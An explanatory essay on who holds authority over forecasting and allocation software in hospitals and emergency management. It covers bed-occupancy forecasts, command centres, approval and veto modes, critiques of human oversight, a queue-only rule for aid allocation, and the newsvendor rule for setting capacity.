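# Human authority over AI-driven logistics and resource allocation in healthcare and emergency management

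## What do these systems do, and who decides now?

Hospitals, ambulance services and emergency agencies use software to forecast how many people will need help and, in some places, to propose where beds, staff, vehicles and supplies should go. Human authority over that software means that forecasting runs in the background while named people decide on allocation and response, can reject a proposal, and are accountable for the result. Some of the software uses machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past data. Some uses a *rules-based algorithm*, a fixed formula or scoring rule written by people, and much of the published experience comes from this older kind.

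A *planning tool* is software that forecasts demand or supply but changes nothing by itself. An *execution decision* commits a resource, such as by assigning a bed, sending an ambulance or releasing stock. Between the two, the system may make a *recommendation*, which is a proposed allocation that has not yet taken effect.

### A winter surge in four steps

Suppose that three hospitals agree to share spare intensive-care beds over the winter, and flu comes early. Hospital A has 20 intensive-care beds and 18 patients in them. It admits three such patients a day on average, and each stays eight days on average. Hospital B is full. Hospital C has six empty beds. (The hospitals and numbers are invented, but the method resembles one that a real hospital used.)

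The forecast comes first, and it is mostly bookkeeping: tomorrow's patients are today's, plus arrivals, minus departures. If lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution, every patient has the same chance of leaving on a given day however long they have been there, here 1 − e^(−1/8), or about 12 per cent. The expected number of patients N then follows

N(tomorrow) = (N(today) + 3) × e^(−1/8)

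which gives 18.5 tomorrow, just over 20 on day five and 20.6 on day seven. Averages hide what the head of the unit most needs to know, which is the chance of running out. If daily arrivals vary at random around three (a Poisson distribution), the chance that Hospital A has more patients than beds rises from about one in six tomorrow to about one in two on day seven. So far nobody has moved a patient.

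The system then recommends sending one of Hospital A's three daily admissions to Hospital C for the coming week. By the same arithmetic, Hospital A's expected count on day seven drops to about 16, and Hospital C gains between four and five patients, who fit into its six empty beds. Moving two of today's patients instead would do far less, because more than half of such patients would have left by day seven anyway. The recommendation also depends on choices that no forecast can settle, such as how many beds Hospital C should keep free for its own area.

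Then people make execution decisions. The intensive-care doctors at both hospitals agree on a patient, a bed manager at Hospital C assigns the bed, and a dispatcher sends an ambulance with a suitable crew. At this stage, an authorised person may *override* the system by replacing its output with another decision, before or as that output takes effect. For example, the doctor at Hospital C might accept a patient only every other day because two of her nurses are ill, which a count of beds would not show. In a *review or appeal*, someone challenges a decision after it has been made, as when a family complains about a transfer. This may change future practice, but it comes too late to stop that transfer.

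Delivery is the last step, and it depends on the crew, the road, the ventilator and a nurse at the destination. Even after a good forecast and a sensible decision, delivery can fail if the bed is not clean or the road is icy.

A Canadian hospital worked much like this during the pandemic. In April 2021 many intensive-care units around Toronto were full, and other regions were asked to take patients. In *A forecasting tool for a hospital to plan inbound transfers*, Begen, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) describe the spreadsheet they built for London Health Sciences Centre, a two-site teaching hospital in London, Ontario. Staff entered the current patients in six wards, recent arrivals and lengths of stay, the number of open beds, and the number of outside patients the hospital might take. The spreadsheet simulated the following week 400 times and counted, for each ward and day, how often patients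 outnumbered beds. In one scenario, accepting two extra intensive-care patients every other day pushed a unit's occupancy above 120 per cent within four days.

The spreadsheet model produced projections but did not recommend actions. A regional and provincial command centre set the expected number of incoming patients, the hospital's operations director presented the scenarios, and an executive committee considered whether to open beds or cut planned activity. Staff ran the model once or twice a week from May 2021 to February 2022. Begen and colleagues say its projections mostly matched what followed, but they give no error figures with the claim. Using a learned model instead would not change the division of labour, but this tool's accuracy is no guide to a learned model's, because it was a simulation with rules that people had written.

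Other countries set up transfers on a larger scale. *The SCATTER project* describes how German authorities divided the country into five regions, each with a single contact point that coordinates transfers within the region and with the rest of the country. *Forecasting models to guide intensive care COVID-19 capacities in Germany* presents forecasts for the same regions. For each day, the modellers divided the number of intensive-care beds that COVID-19 patients occupied by the previous day's number; a ratio above 1 meant that the region's need for beds was growing.

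From October 2020 through March 2021, a Dutch hospital that normally ran 20 intensive-care beds had an average of 8.5 COVID-19 patients in intensive care. *Managing Hospital Capacity* estimates that the average would have been 12.8 if the hospital had transferred nobody. The estimate is based on multiplying the number of transfers by an average stay of 11 days, so it assumes that the transferred patients were typical.

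### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

"A human is in control" can describe quite different jobs. In *approval mode*, nothing happens until a person agrees, so the regional coordinator in the winter surge would have to approve each transfer. In *veto mode*, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. The coordinator would monitor the transfers and step in only when one looked wrong, and if she had ten minutes to object but was on the telephone for twelve, the transfer would go ahead.

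A medical director who sets the rules may never see an individual case. Suppose he signs a plan in October under which Hospital C opens two more beds whenever the forecast chance of overflow at Hospital A passes 40 per cent. When that happens one night in January, the beds open while he is asleep. The 40 per cent threshold is a *pre-agreed trigger*, a forecast level approved in advance at which money or action is released. Engineers divide these positions into finer levels of automation, but the practical difference is whether a person does the thinking before each allocation, during a short window, or months ahead.

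People in any of these jobs can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject it even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. Managers often look for these problems using the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people change, but it is a poor sign by itself. If the coordinator changes 3 recommendations out of 60, the system may be very good or she may have stopped reading them. If she changes 30, the system may be bad or she may dislike it.

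### Who holds authority today

Authority mostly rests with the people who held it before the software was introduced. Doctors decide whether a patient needs a bed, and a bed manager, often a senior nurse, decides which one. An ambulance dispatcher decides which vehicle goes to which call, usually with the help of scripted questions that sort calls by urgency. These questions are a rules-based algorithm that long predates the current interest in AI. A triage officer, who is a clinician, ranks patients when several need the same thing at once.

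When an event outgrows normal management, emergency services switch to incident command, a structure hospitals have also adopted. One incident commander holds overall authority and delegates to section chiefs: operations runs the work, planning monitors the situation and prepares for what comes next, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance tracks costs. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Care and Scarce Resource Decision-Making*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness information service, describes the role of Incident Command in a hospital. Incident Command expands care to match the size of the event, is responsible for knowing what is short or about to run short, and brings clinical experts into decisions about which services to cut. It also tells staff what it is doing and why, so that a doctor who rations a drug does not carry the responsibility alone.

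The same guidance sorts hospital strain into three levels. Under *conventional* conditions, a hospital provides its usual quality of care by fully using its existing beds, staff and supplies. Under *contingency* conditions, it adapts substantially, for example by keeping critical-care patients in the surgical recovery area, but still aims for functionally equivalent care. Under *crisis* conditions, it cannot provide the usual quality of care for all patients, and the risk of death or serious harm rises for some or all of them. In the winter surge, Hospital A is at the conventional level with 18 patients and at the contingency level with 22, two of them in the recovery area. It reaches the crisis level if it has no nurse or ventilator for the next patient.

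*Crisis standards of care* are rules for allocating care when resources cannot meet need even after being stretched. At that point, decision-makers must ration care by weighing the needs of all patients together. ASPR TRACIE advises that nobody should make triage decisions alone or without expert opinion, and that hospitals should keep trying to move patients out and bring resources in while they allocate what they have. It also warns against building plans around scoring systems that rank patients for ventilators, because in tests such scores predicted deaths too poorly to determine who gets treatment and often disadvantaged particular groups. Those scores were rules-based, but a learned model that ranks patients also needs to be validated for its intended purpose.

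ASPR TRACIE's guidance for hospitals separates *indicators*, which warn of a possible crisis, from *triggers*, at which the hospital acts automatically. For example, when patients waiting for a ward fill a certain share of emergency-department beds, the hospital might open Incident Command, call staff back or postpone non-emergency procedures. Triggers can be based on current conditions as well as forecasts. The guidance also ranks feedback from bedside staff, which thresholds can't fully capture, as the most important source of information on the risks of current care.

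Authority is weaker between hospitals. Some US regions run Medical Operations Coordination Centers, which arrange transfers from overloaded hospitals to ones with room. A state, an ambulance agency, a health system or a coalition of hospitals may operate one. ASPR TRACIE says such a centre needs both data and granted authority to work. In the winter surge, a coordinator who can see Hospital C's six empty beds but has no power to fill them can only ask the hospital to take patients.

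### How far hospitals have gone

Forecasting has spread further than automated allocation. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a tool that predicts emergency admissions three weeks ahead and alerts staff to likely surges. According to the UK government's December 2025 press release *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, 50 health-service organisations use it, with 170 active users a month, or between three and four per organisation. The tool draws on temperature forecasts, past admissions and the day of the week, and staff use its output to plan shifts and beds. Ministers expect it to shorten waits, but the release contains no measurements of its effect on them.

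*The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) cites figures that 71 per cent of US hospitals use some predictive AI, but only 68 of 6,093 have a fully operational AI command centre. A command centre is a central room, or its equivalent, from which staff manage beds, transfers and discharges using shared live data. The one at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore brought together the staff who take transfer calls, assign beds, arrange transport and handle admissions. Varghese reports that emergency patients there got a bed 38 per cent faster once a doctor had decided to admit them. He also cautions that such figures do not prove causation, and that the "AI" in these centres may be anything from machine learning to simple predictive rules.

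The best-documented case is Bradford Royal Infirmary, in the north of England, which introduced a command centre in 2019. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) describes a wall of displays that refreshes every three minutes from the electronic patient record. The displays cover the hospital's overall capacity, the state of the emergency department, transfers, discharge tasks and patients who are getting worse. The system raises alerts but, whatever it is labelled, does not propose allocations.

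Mebrahtu and colleagues compared Bradford with nearby hospitals in Calderdale and Huddersfield from January 2018 to August 2021. After the improvement programme began, the death rate among emergency admissions fell at both Bradford and the comparison hospitals, and the difference between the sites was not statistically significant in any of the programme's four phases. Readmissions within 72 hours fell at Bradford for most of the period and rose at the comparison hospitals, although that rise accounts for a large part of the gap. When the researchers modelled the introduction of the software alone, without the wider reorganisation of work, they found no effect on any of their safety measures.

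Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, interviewed or observed 36 staff for the full evaluation. Staff felt more in control of the hospital, and credited this more to how they had adapted to the technology than to the technology itself. The evaluation found no conclusive change in patient flow or data quality. Local and central decision-making were also in tension, understandably, since ward sisters know their patients while command centre staff can see the whole hospital, and both have a fair claim to decide where the next patient goes.

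Two weaknesses in the comparison could hide a real benefit. The pandemic struck within months of the centre's activation, and the evaluators learned late on that the comparison site had visited Bradford and copied parts of the idea. Still, Varghese repeats reports that Bradford cut bed misallocations by 90 per cent and raised early discharges from 35 to 54 per cent, and those figures alone give far too favourable a picture. A 2023 review, *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, found strong support for centralised systems in early studies but described the literature as sparse. Its evidence includes before-and-after results, such as a shorter average stay in one New York emergency department after it introduced a new information system. Bradford shows why relying on such results is risky, because its falling death rate would have looked like a success without a comparison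 site.

### Emergency management

Emergency managers, the officials who prepare for and coordinate the response to floods, fires and storms, are at an earlier stage. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the US market by the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest picture of what they could buy. The team listed 45 areas of emergency-management work, then searched between October 2025 and March 2026 for products that might support them, using language models, company databases, web searches, conference exhibitor lists and recommendations. They found 1,892 candidates and narrowed them to 1,179 products from 717 companies. Software agents then collected each product's features from public sources, with automated and human checks.

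Of those products, 53 per cent serve response, 36 per cent recovery and 12 per cent preparedness (the figures are rounded). About half were built for emergency management or have a documented use in it, while more than 40 per cent are general-purpose products. Each of the 45 areas has at least nine products, but most handle only a small part of a job, so an agency would have to combine several. One in five cannot function without another product, and many need a working internet connection. Coordination between organisations, such as three hospitals sharing beds, is among the clearest gaps.

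The count measures the supply of products, since Jensen and colleagues relied almost entirely on public information and did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform. They judge from other evidence that most state, local, tribal and territorial emergency offices are in the earliest stages of adoption, with larger and better-funded places ahead. Their search method favoured products with a strong online presence, so the total of 1,179 probably over-represents companies that advertise their AI.

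*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), written for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes what practitioners want from AI. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. Participants suggested 40 uses for AI. They raised situational awareness, meaning an accurate and current picture of what is happening, much more often than any other category, and within it they saw the most promise in forecasts to support decisions. They raised planning about half as often, including tools that would detect when conditions call for an action already in the plan.

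Logistics was lower on the list, raised mainly by large cities and nonprofits with many people and a lot of equipment to move. They wanted help with allocating and tracking resources, monitoring deployments and speeding up emergency purchases. One nonprofit executive wanted early forecasts to help send resources to the worst-hit places. Another hoped to empty shelters sooner by matching people whose homes needed repair with organisations that could do the work. Part of the difficulty is more about funding than information. One official said their jurisdiction has no shared emergency fund, so each department pays for whatever it deploys, and departments negotiate over resources during the incident.

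The workshops were conversations with people who agreed to take part, so the rankings are a guide to priorities and cannot be generalised to the whole profession. The Markle Foundation funded both this work and the RAND survey, and it set up the project to advance the use of AI in emergencies. Participants nevertheless worried about accuracy, privacy and the loss of human judgement. The tools they described using today are modest: spreadsheets, mapping software, and language models for notes, research and draft plans. Some staff use language models through personal accounts and enter only public information. The Markle Foundation's companion report to the two studies, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), interprets this as a sign of both risk and unmet demand.

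The workshop participants held that AI should augment human judgement and that public officials should stay accountable for decisions based on AI. Public safety organisations in one city are already developing dispatch software along these lines, which sends emergency notifications automatically after a person has approved them. This is approval mode applied to messages. The workshop report describes no comparable system that commits vehicles or supplies.

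## Why keep allocation decisions with people at all?

In May 2026 a panel of emergency and defence officials in the United Arab Emirates agreed with the workshop participants that AI may advise but people must decide. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), a newspaper account of the panel, records opinions rather than evidence, and one speaker's opinion gives a reason to doubt that view. Ben Kite, a former director of British defence intelligence, argued that failures in a crisis usually come from how people interpret information, and rarely from a lack of it. If he is right, keeping decisions with people does not remove the source of most failures.

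### The arguments for automation

Speed is the most obvious argument for automating allocation decisions. An official from the Emirati national operations centre told the panel that his teams often had 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats. Software can raise alerts faster than anyone can read them, which makes approval mode a bottleneck. But the official said people did make the decisions within those 90 seconds, and he wanted to automate low-level responses while keeping people for high-stakes decisions. Many allocation decisions also allow more time than missile attacks do. In the invented winter surge, Hospital A could see its shortage coming a week ahead.

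A second argument for using a formula is consistency. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, writes that judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and that doing more of one means doing less of the other. A formula gives two patients with the same recorded data the same rank, even at the end of a night shift. Australia's government has used this argument to defend an algorithm that staff may not override. But a formula uses only what is in the record. If one of two patients lives alone and nobody entered that fact, the formula will always ignore the difference between them.

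People also favour members of their own group. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, cites a meta-analysis that puts this favouritism at about a third of a standard deviation, and somewhat higher when people depend on each other. The meta-analysis covers experiments on cooperation, not studies of bed managers, but Kite's remark that biases grow under pressure suggests that a crisis would not reduce the effect.

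Software can favour some people over others because of gaps in its data, even though it has no local loyalties and doesn't get tired. A cash programme in Togo used machine learning on mobile-phone records to find the poorest 29 per cent, and in its rural evaluation it missed 53 per cent of the people it was meant to reach. In Togo 79 per cent of men own a phone but only 53 per cent of women do, so the data had a gap, especially for women, before anyone fitted a model. Nowak reports that choosing whole areas instead would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. A fixed formula based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a national register that Togo lacked.

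The last argument for handing these decisions to software is scale, since people cannot compare as many options. Nowak's planner compares up to 81 aid packages for each of 400,000 simulated households, or some 32 million combinations, and a workstation evaluates one household's packages in under half a millisecond. In a smaller test with 12,000 households, its plan achieved 99.4 per cent of the benefit achieved by a planner with full knowledge of the simulated world, and 1.38 times the benefit of a simple equal-cash scheme. Nowak calls this a measure of search inside a world he designed, not a forecast of help to real families. Even taken at face value, the result only supports letting software calculate a proposal, and a regional coordinator can still decide whether to carry it out.

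### The arguments for human authority

The usual argument for keeping these decisions with people is that they know things missing from the data. In one of the panel's examples, operators delayed an interception because there were civilians below. In the winter surge, the missing fact was that two nurses were off sick. Green answers part of this argument well. He says that if a tool regularly leaves out something that matters, the institution should add it or stop using the tool, because people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures, without noticing. His answer doesn't cover facts that nobody could have listed in advance, such as a flooded access road. Those facts are a reason to place authority close to the ward or the street, since a coordinator who looks at the same dashboard as the software has little to add.

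Value choices, such as how many beds Hospital C should keep free for its own area, are different because no additional data would settle them. Nowak cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Any scoring formula therefore contains a choice, and someone with a mandate should make it. However, this supports human authority over the *rule* much more than over each case. A dispatcher at three in the morning has no better mandate than the software to decide that large families wait longer, but the medical director who signs a plan in October after consulting others does.

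Another reason is the right to ask why a decision was made. Nowak wants the last word to stay with a person who can answer. Software can supply some reasons too. A field officer could read the 120 weights that produce Nowak's need score, but the choice of aid package also depends on a network of 12,677 parameters that nobody can read in the same way. A person who merely accepted a recommendation has no reasons beyond it either. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, told the panel that responsibility for a wrong recommendation lies with "the person who presses the button". That seems fair only if the person had some way of knowing the recommendation was wrong.

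Finally, a person can stop a fault that would otherwise repeat. A careless bed manager harms patients in one hospital, while a bad formula harms people everywhere it runs. Nowak's own tests contain a good example. He scored 3,385 refugee households from a survey in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, which lacked data on how families cope with food shortages. His first version filled the gap with values borrowed from households in Kismayo, Somalia. When he redrew the borrowed values 100 times, 22 per cent of the Bangladeshi households moved in and out of the neediest 15 per cent depending on the draw. He then gave the borrowed values no weight. (This was a test on old survey data, and no family's aid depended on it.)

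Someone approving those households one by one would have seen a plausible number each time. The fault showed up only in the repeated runs, so the people who watch a system's totals must have the power to halt it, as well as the person approving each case.

### Green's objection

All of this depends on people being able to do the checking, and Green argues that mostly they can't. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which includes approval mode and veto mode but not the medical director's October plan.

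He begins by sorting 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that people keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He then asks whether each kind of requirement protects anyone.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add a person who clicks "accept". Many also let people ask for a human review afterwards, which puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed. Letting staff override the tool is a better safeguard in theory than in practice. Green cites studies in which people reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, and evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, typically with worse results. Policies that call for meaningful human involvement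 never define it, though they imply that reviewers should be free to disagree with the tool, understand it and avoid relying on it. Reviewers who are free to disagree can still reject good advice and follow bad advice. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

These findings reflect a difficulty in the job. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

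Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, it gives institutions an excuse to use poor tools. His clearest case is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence. But the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to consult it if it changes none. Oversight policies also shift blame from vendors and leaders to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial-recognition match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

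He adds that even perfect checking would not make a tool acceptable if it is unjust when it works. An example in allocation might be a formula that accurately identifies the patients who are cheapest to treat and puts them first.

His alternative moves the burden to the institution, which must justify the tool before using it. The institution should rule out some uses altogether. For the rest, how work is divided between people and the tool should depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how well independent testing supports the tool, given the stakes.

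| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide; software assists only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy tool** | Software decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; software assists only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

In the winter surge, the forecast of next week's patients belongs at the bottom left if it has passed its tests, and the choice of which patient to move belongs on the right. When people and software share a decision, Green wants experiments before launch, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, to show that people can oversee the tool and that decisions improve. He would also require the agency to plan how it will monitor overrides after launch, publish its case, and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. City departments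 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly need the council's consent for surveillance technology.

### How well does the objection hold?

Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and some of the court tools are fixed point-scoring formulas rather than learned models. Scores are probably also hard to check in hospitals, but the problem may be smaller there. A bed coordinator finds out within days whether a unit overflowed, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. In one exception Green reports, staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

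His burden of proof is also lopsided. Where evidence is missing, he would usually leave the decision with people alone, and he demands no equivalent trial of them. Yet he accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than public servants do. A hospital that relies on unaided human judgment while the trials run may therefore harm patients by using the worse method.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote Green's call for institutional oversight but keep the human overseer and adjust the role to the risk. People monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looks odd. They take an active part in medium- and high-risk decisions, and in the most sensitive settings they hold final command over the whole system. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce attention, and Kandikatla and Radeljić admit that review can cause delay in a medical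 emergency and that putting a person in the loop can create a scapegoat. But the scheme prescribes the most checking where the stakes are highest, which helps only if the checking works. Sorting decisions by risk doesn't provide the proof of this that Green wants from institutions.

Nowak concedes that oversight policies often fail in practice, and he limits what the software may do instead of relying on a vigilant reviewer.

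### May queue, may not reject

Nowak proposed a rule at a humanitarian conference in Dubai in August 2026 that an AI system may put people in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. He built the rule into the design he published that November. He would tolerate a mistake that sends a field worker on a wasted trip, but not one that deprives a family of aid. The rule is still an untested proposal, since Nowak is the project's only author, funds it himself, and has not yet trained anything on real people's judgements.

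Requiring human review of refusals prevents software from turning people down without anyone seeing the decision. But when there isn't enough for everyone, a low place in the queue can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose 600 households are waiting and staff review 20 a day. The last household waits 30 working days. If the money runs out after the first 240 approvals, the households further down get nothing, even though the software has rejected nobody. The consequences are worse for a patient who needs intensive care tonight and is seventh in line for six beds.

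Nowak's demonstration shows how this happens. With a budget of 12 million dollars, his planner gave packages to 109,650 of the 400,000 simulated households. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, only 384 got one. The other 616 had almost the same median score, but their basic needs cost more (a median of 163 dollars a month, against 105), largely because the households were bigger. The household ranked 281st in need lacked 97 per cent of what it needed to live on and got nothing, while the one ranked 221,544th lacked less than 6 per cent and got about six dollars a month.

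The planner ranks packages by benefit per dollar, but its measure of benefit ignores household size. Closing the same proportional gap earns the same credit for eight adults as for two. Cost rises with household size to the power of 0.85, so helping eight adults costs 4^0.85, or about 3.2 times as much as helping two, before administrative costs. The larger household therefore earns less than a third as much credit per dollar. If the planner counted people instead, the larger household would rank higher, because the money would reach four times as many people for 3.2 times the cost. Nobody reviewing the queue from the top would see this choice of measure, which determines who gets help.

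A later version adds a gate that admits only the highest-scoring households to planning. The gate can exclude people in need even if the ranking is perfect. In the Kismayo survey, 32 per cent of households were in the two worst categories of food insecurity, so a gate that admits 15 per cent of households can reach at most 47 per cent of that group.

Nowak acknowledges the problem and says that correcting the bias against large households would need an explicit fairness constraint. He adds that reviewers must know the queue ranks cases by what money can fix, not by who is worst off. His rule still does not settle who approves the ranking, how long a case may wait, or whether a reviewer can move someone up from the bottom. It also lets a person reject everyone below a line without looking at their cases, so Green's objection applies again. A deadline for a person to examine each case would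 help, provided that the programme holds back some money or beds for the cases it reaches last.

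## When does a demand forecast become an allocation decision?

A programme can hold back beds for the cases it reaches last only if it prepared enough beds in the first place, and that number usually starts with a forecast. Demand predictions can directly inform how many nurses a hospital schedules and how much capacity it needs, as *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (2024) points out. On paper, the forecast stays in the background. In practice, it becomes an allocation decision once somebody has fixed in advance what follows from it, such as a number of beds, a place for the supplies or a threshold for action. Whoever chose those settings has then made much of the decision, perhaps without noticing. (Whether the law treats a preparatory tool as part of the decision is a separate question.)

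### How a bed forecast is made

During the pandemic, health leaders in north-west London met at least once a week as a "Gold Command" group, and an NHS analyst team began giving them forecasts of how many beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) describes and evaluates the method, which was kept simple so that an ordinary health-service team could run it.

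The inputs were daily counts of positive tests among adults and the share of each age band with two vaccine doses. The team assumed vaccination was 90 per cent effective. If 1,000 people tested positive in a band where 80 per cent had two doses, the team counted them as 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 280 "unprotected" cases. It smoothed these counts over 14 days and fitted a linear regression, which finds the multiple of past cases that best matches the number of occupied beds. Patients reach hospital some days after a positive test, so the team tried delays of three to ten days and kept whichever had worked best over the latest fortnight.

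That delay is also the forecast's *horizon*, or how far ahead it reaches. If demand for beds follows cases by six days, today's case counts are enough to forecast bed demand up to six days ahead. Longer forecasts require forecasting the cases too.

Planners also need a range, because a single number doesn't show how wrong the forecast might be. A 95 per cent range should contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. On 21 July 2021, the version of the model with separate age bands forecast 165 occupied beds for 27 July, with a range from 0 to 387, which is too wide to plan with. A simpler version without age bands forecast 164, with a range from 154 to 175. The actual figure was 192. From July to mid-October, the simpler version's ranges contained the true figure only 34 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the other version, so a manager who preferred the narrower range would probably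 have picked the less reliable one.

The last step is to check forecasts against what happened. Until 18 October, the age-band version's average error was 10.8 per cent. It then rose to 20.0 per cent, and from 16 December, as the Omicron variant spread, to 110.4 per cent. Over the same three periods, the share of true figures inside the 95 per cent range fell from 98 per cent to 42 per cent and then to 8 per cent. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so some of the Omicron forecasts must have been more than double the true figure. The method relied on a stable link between cases and beds, and Lovett and colleagues suggest that Omicron's different clinical picture and people's immunity from earlier infections weakened that link.

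Even this background tool depended on human judgement. When the link between cases and beds seemed to change, the analysts discussed it with clinicians and chose a new starting date for the training data. Lovett and colleagues later dated the two breakdowns with a control chart, which flags a run of eight or more errors on one side of the earlier average. They recommend checking errors continually, because a chart drawn afterwards cannot help the people planning that week's beds.

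Forecasting gets harder as the unit gets smaller. Palmer, Manataki and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of forecasting future critical care bed availability using bed management data*, studied a 12-bed children's intensive care unit in Scotland, using daily counts of beds, admissions, discharges and transfers. They tested the forecasts on old records, not in actual planning. One day ahead, the forecast number of free beds was off by 1.33 on average, a large error when the question is often whether any bed will be free. When predicting whether there would be a free bed, the model gave a day with one a higher score than a day without one 78 per cent of the time at one day ahead and 73 per cent at 14 days (75 and 69 per cent on the final test data), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Simple linear models predicted the number of beds as well as neural networks did.

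In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) forecast how many patients would leave two hospitals in the same US system between noon and 4 p.m. Their models used data such as the number of active discharge orders and how long patients had been in bed. Adding data from the other hospital made no significant difference in their main tests.

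| What the forecast covered | Design | Horizon | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients in north-west London hospitals | Live forecasts, July 2021 to January 2022 | 3 to 10 days | 10.8%, then 20.0%, then 110.4% |
| Free beds in a 12-bed Scottish unit | Tested afterwards on records from 2012 to 2019 | 1, 7 and 14 days | 1.33, 1.55 and 1.61 beds |
| Afternoon discharges, 505-bed US hospital | Tested afterwards on records from 2017 to 2023 | 0 to 4 hours before noon | 11% rising to 16% |
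| Afternoon discharges, 56-bed US hospital | Same | Same | 24% rising to 35% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But the two US hospitals used the same method and shared a records system, and the forecasts for the smaller one were about twice as far off. Chance events average out over hundreds of beds but not over a dozen. Forecasts are therefore least accurate for a single ward, where a bed manager may have only one bed to give.

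### From a forecast to a number of beds

Suppose a hospital expects to need 40 beds on a given day next week. Past forecast errors suggest a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6, so demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 34 and 46. If the hospital staffs 40 beds, it has an even chance of running short. How many should it staff?

Let S be the cost of being one bed short and I the cost of one idle bed. The hospital has Q beds staffed and is considering one more. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand does not exceed Q. The extra bed will be useful with probability 1 − F(Q), so on average it saves S × (1 − F(Q)). It will stand idle with probability F(Q), so on average it wastes I × F(Q). Adding beds makes sense until the saving equals the waste, which happens when

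F(Q) = S / (S + I)

The hospital should prepare enough beds that the probability of having enough equals the cost of being one bed short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one bed too many. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one.

If being a bed short is nine times as bad as having one idle, F(Q) should be 9/10. On a normal curve that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the hospital needs 40 + 1.28 × 6, or about 48 beds. If a shortage is only three times as bad, F(Q) should be 3/4, the point lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, and 44 beds are enough.

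The forecast is the same in both cases. Over ten such days, the four extra beds would provide six or seven bed-days of care to patients who would otherwise have gone without a bed, and would stand empty for about 33 bed-days.

Under the rule, the fifth missing bed counts as no worse than the first, which is doubtful in a hospital. The first extra patient can perhaps wait in the recovery area, while the fifth may have no nurse. If harm grows faster than the shortage, the hospital should prepare more beds than the rule gives. An idle bed also does much more harm if its nurse was taken from a busy ward than if she was called in and had nothing else to do.

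### Who approves the ratio?

The ratio is a value choice, even though it can enter the software as a number in a settings file. It expresses how bad an organisation considers turning a patient away compared with paying for an empty bed.

*A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients*, a radiology study, sets the cost of an idle scanning slot at twice that of an overtime slot, because hospital managers generally prefer overtime to idle equipment. With that ratio, the rule gives 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. Ignoring the model's cap on overtime, the reserved slots would cover all emergency patients on only about one day in three. On other days, emergency patients take slots meant for others and staff work late. The paper introduces the 2 "without a loss of generality", which is reasonable for the algebra, but the number affects how often other patients lose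 their slots, and those patients might want to know who chose it.

Sometimes the setting also ranks patients. *Data-Driven Models for Capacity Allocation of Inpatient Beds* applies the rule in a Chinese public hospital, where managers pursue both revenue and equity. Each day the formula divides a care unit's available beds between urgent and regular patients on the waiting list, using a parameter for the relative priority of the two groups. Changing this parameter moves beds from one group to the other without changing the forecast.

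The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a hospital's bookings how it weighs idle time against overruns. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) compared the operating-theatre time that one hospital reserved for heart surgery with the time the operations took. If the bookings were rational and the forecasts unbiased, the hospital gave an idle hour in theatre about 60 per cent more weight than an hour of overrun.

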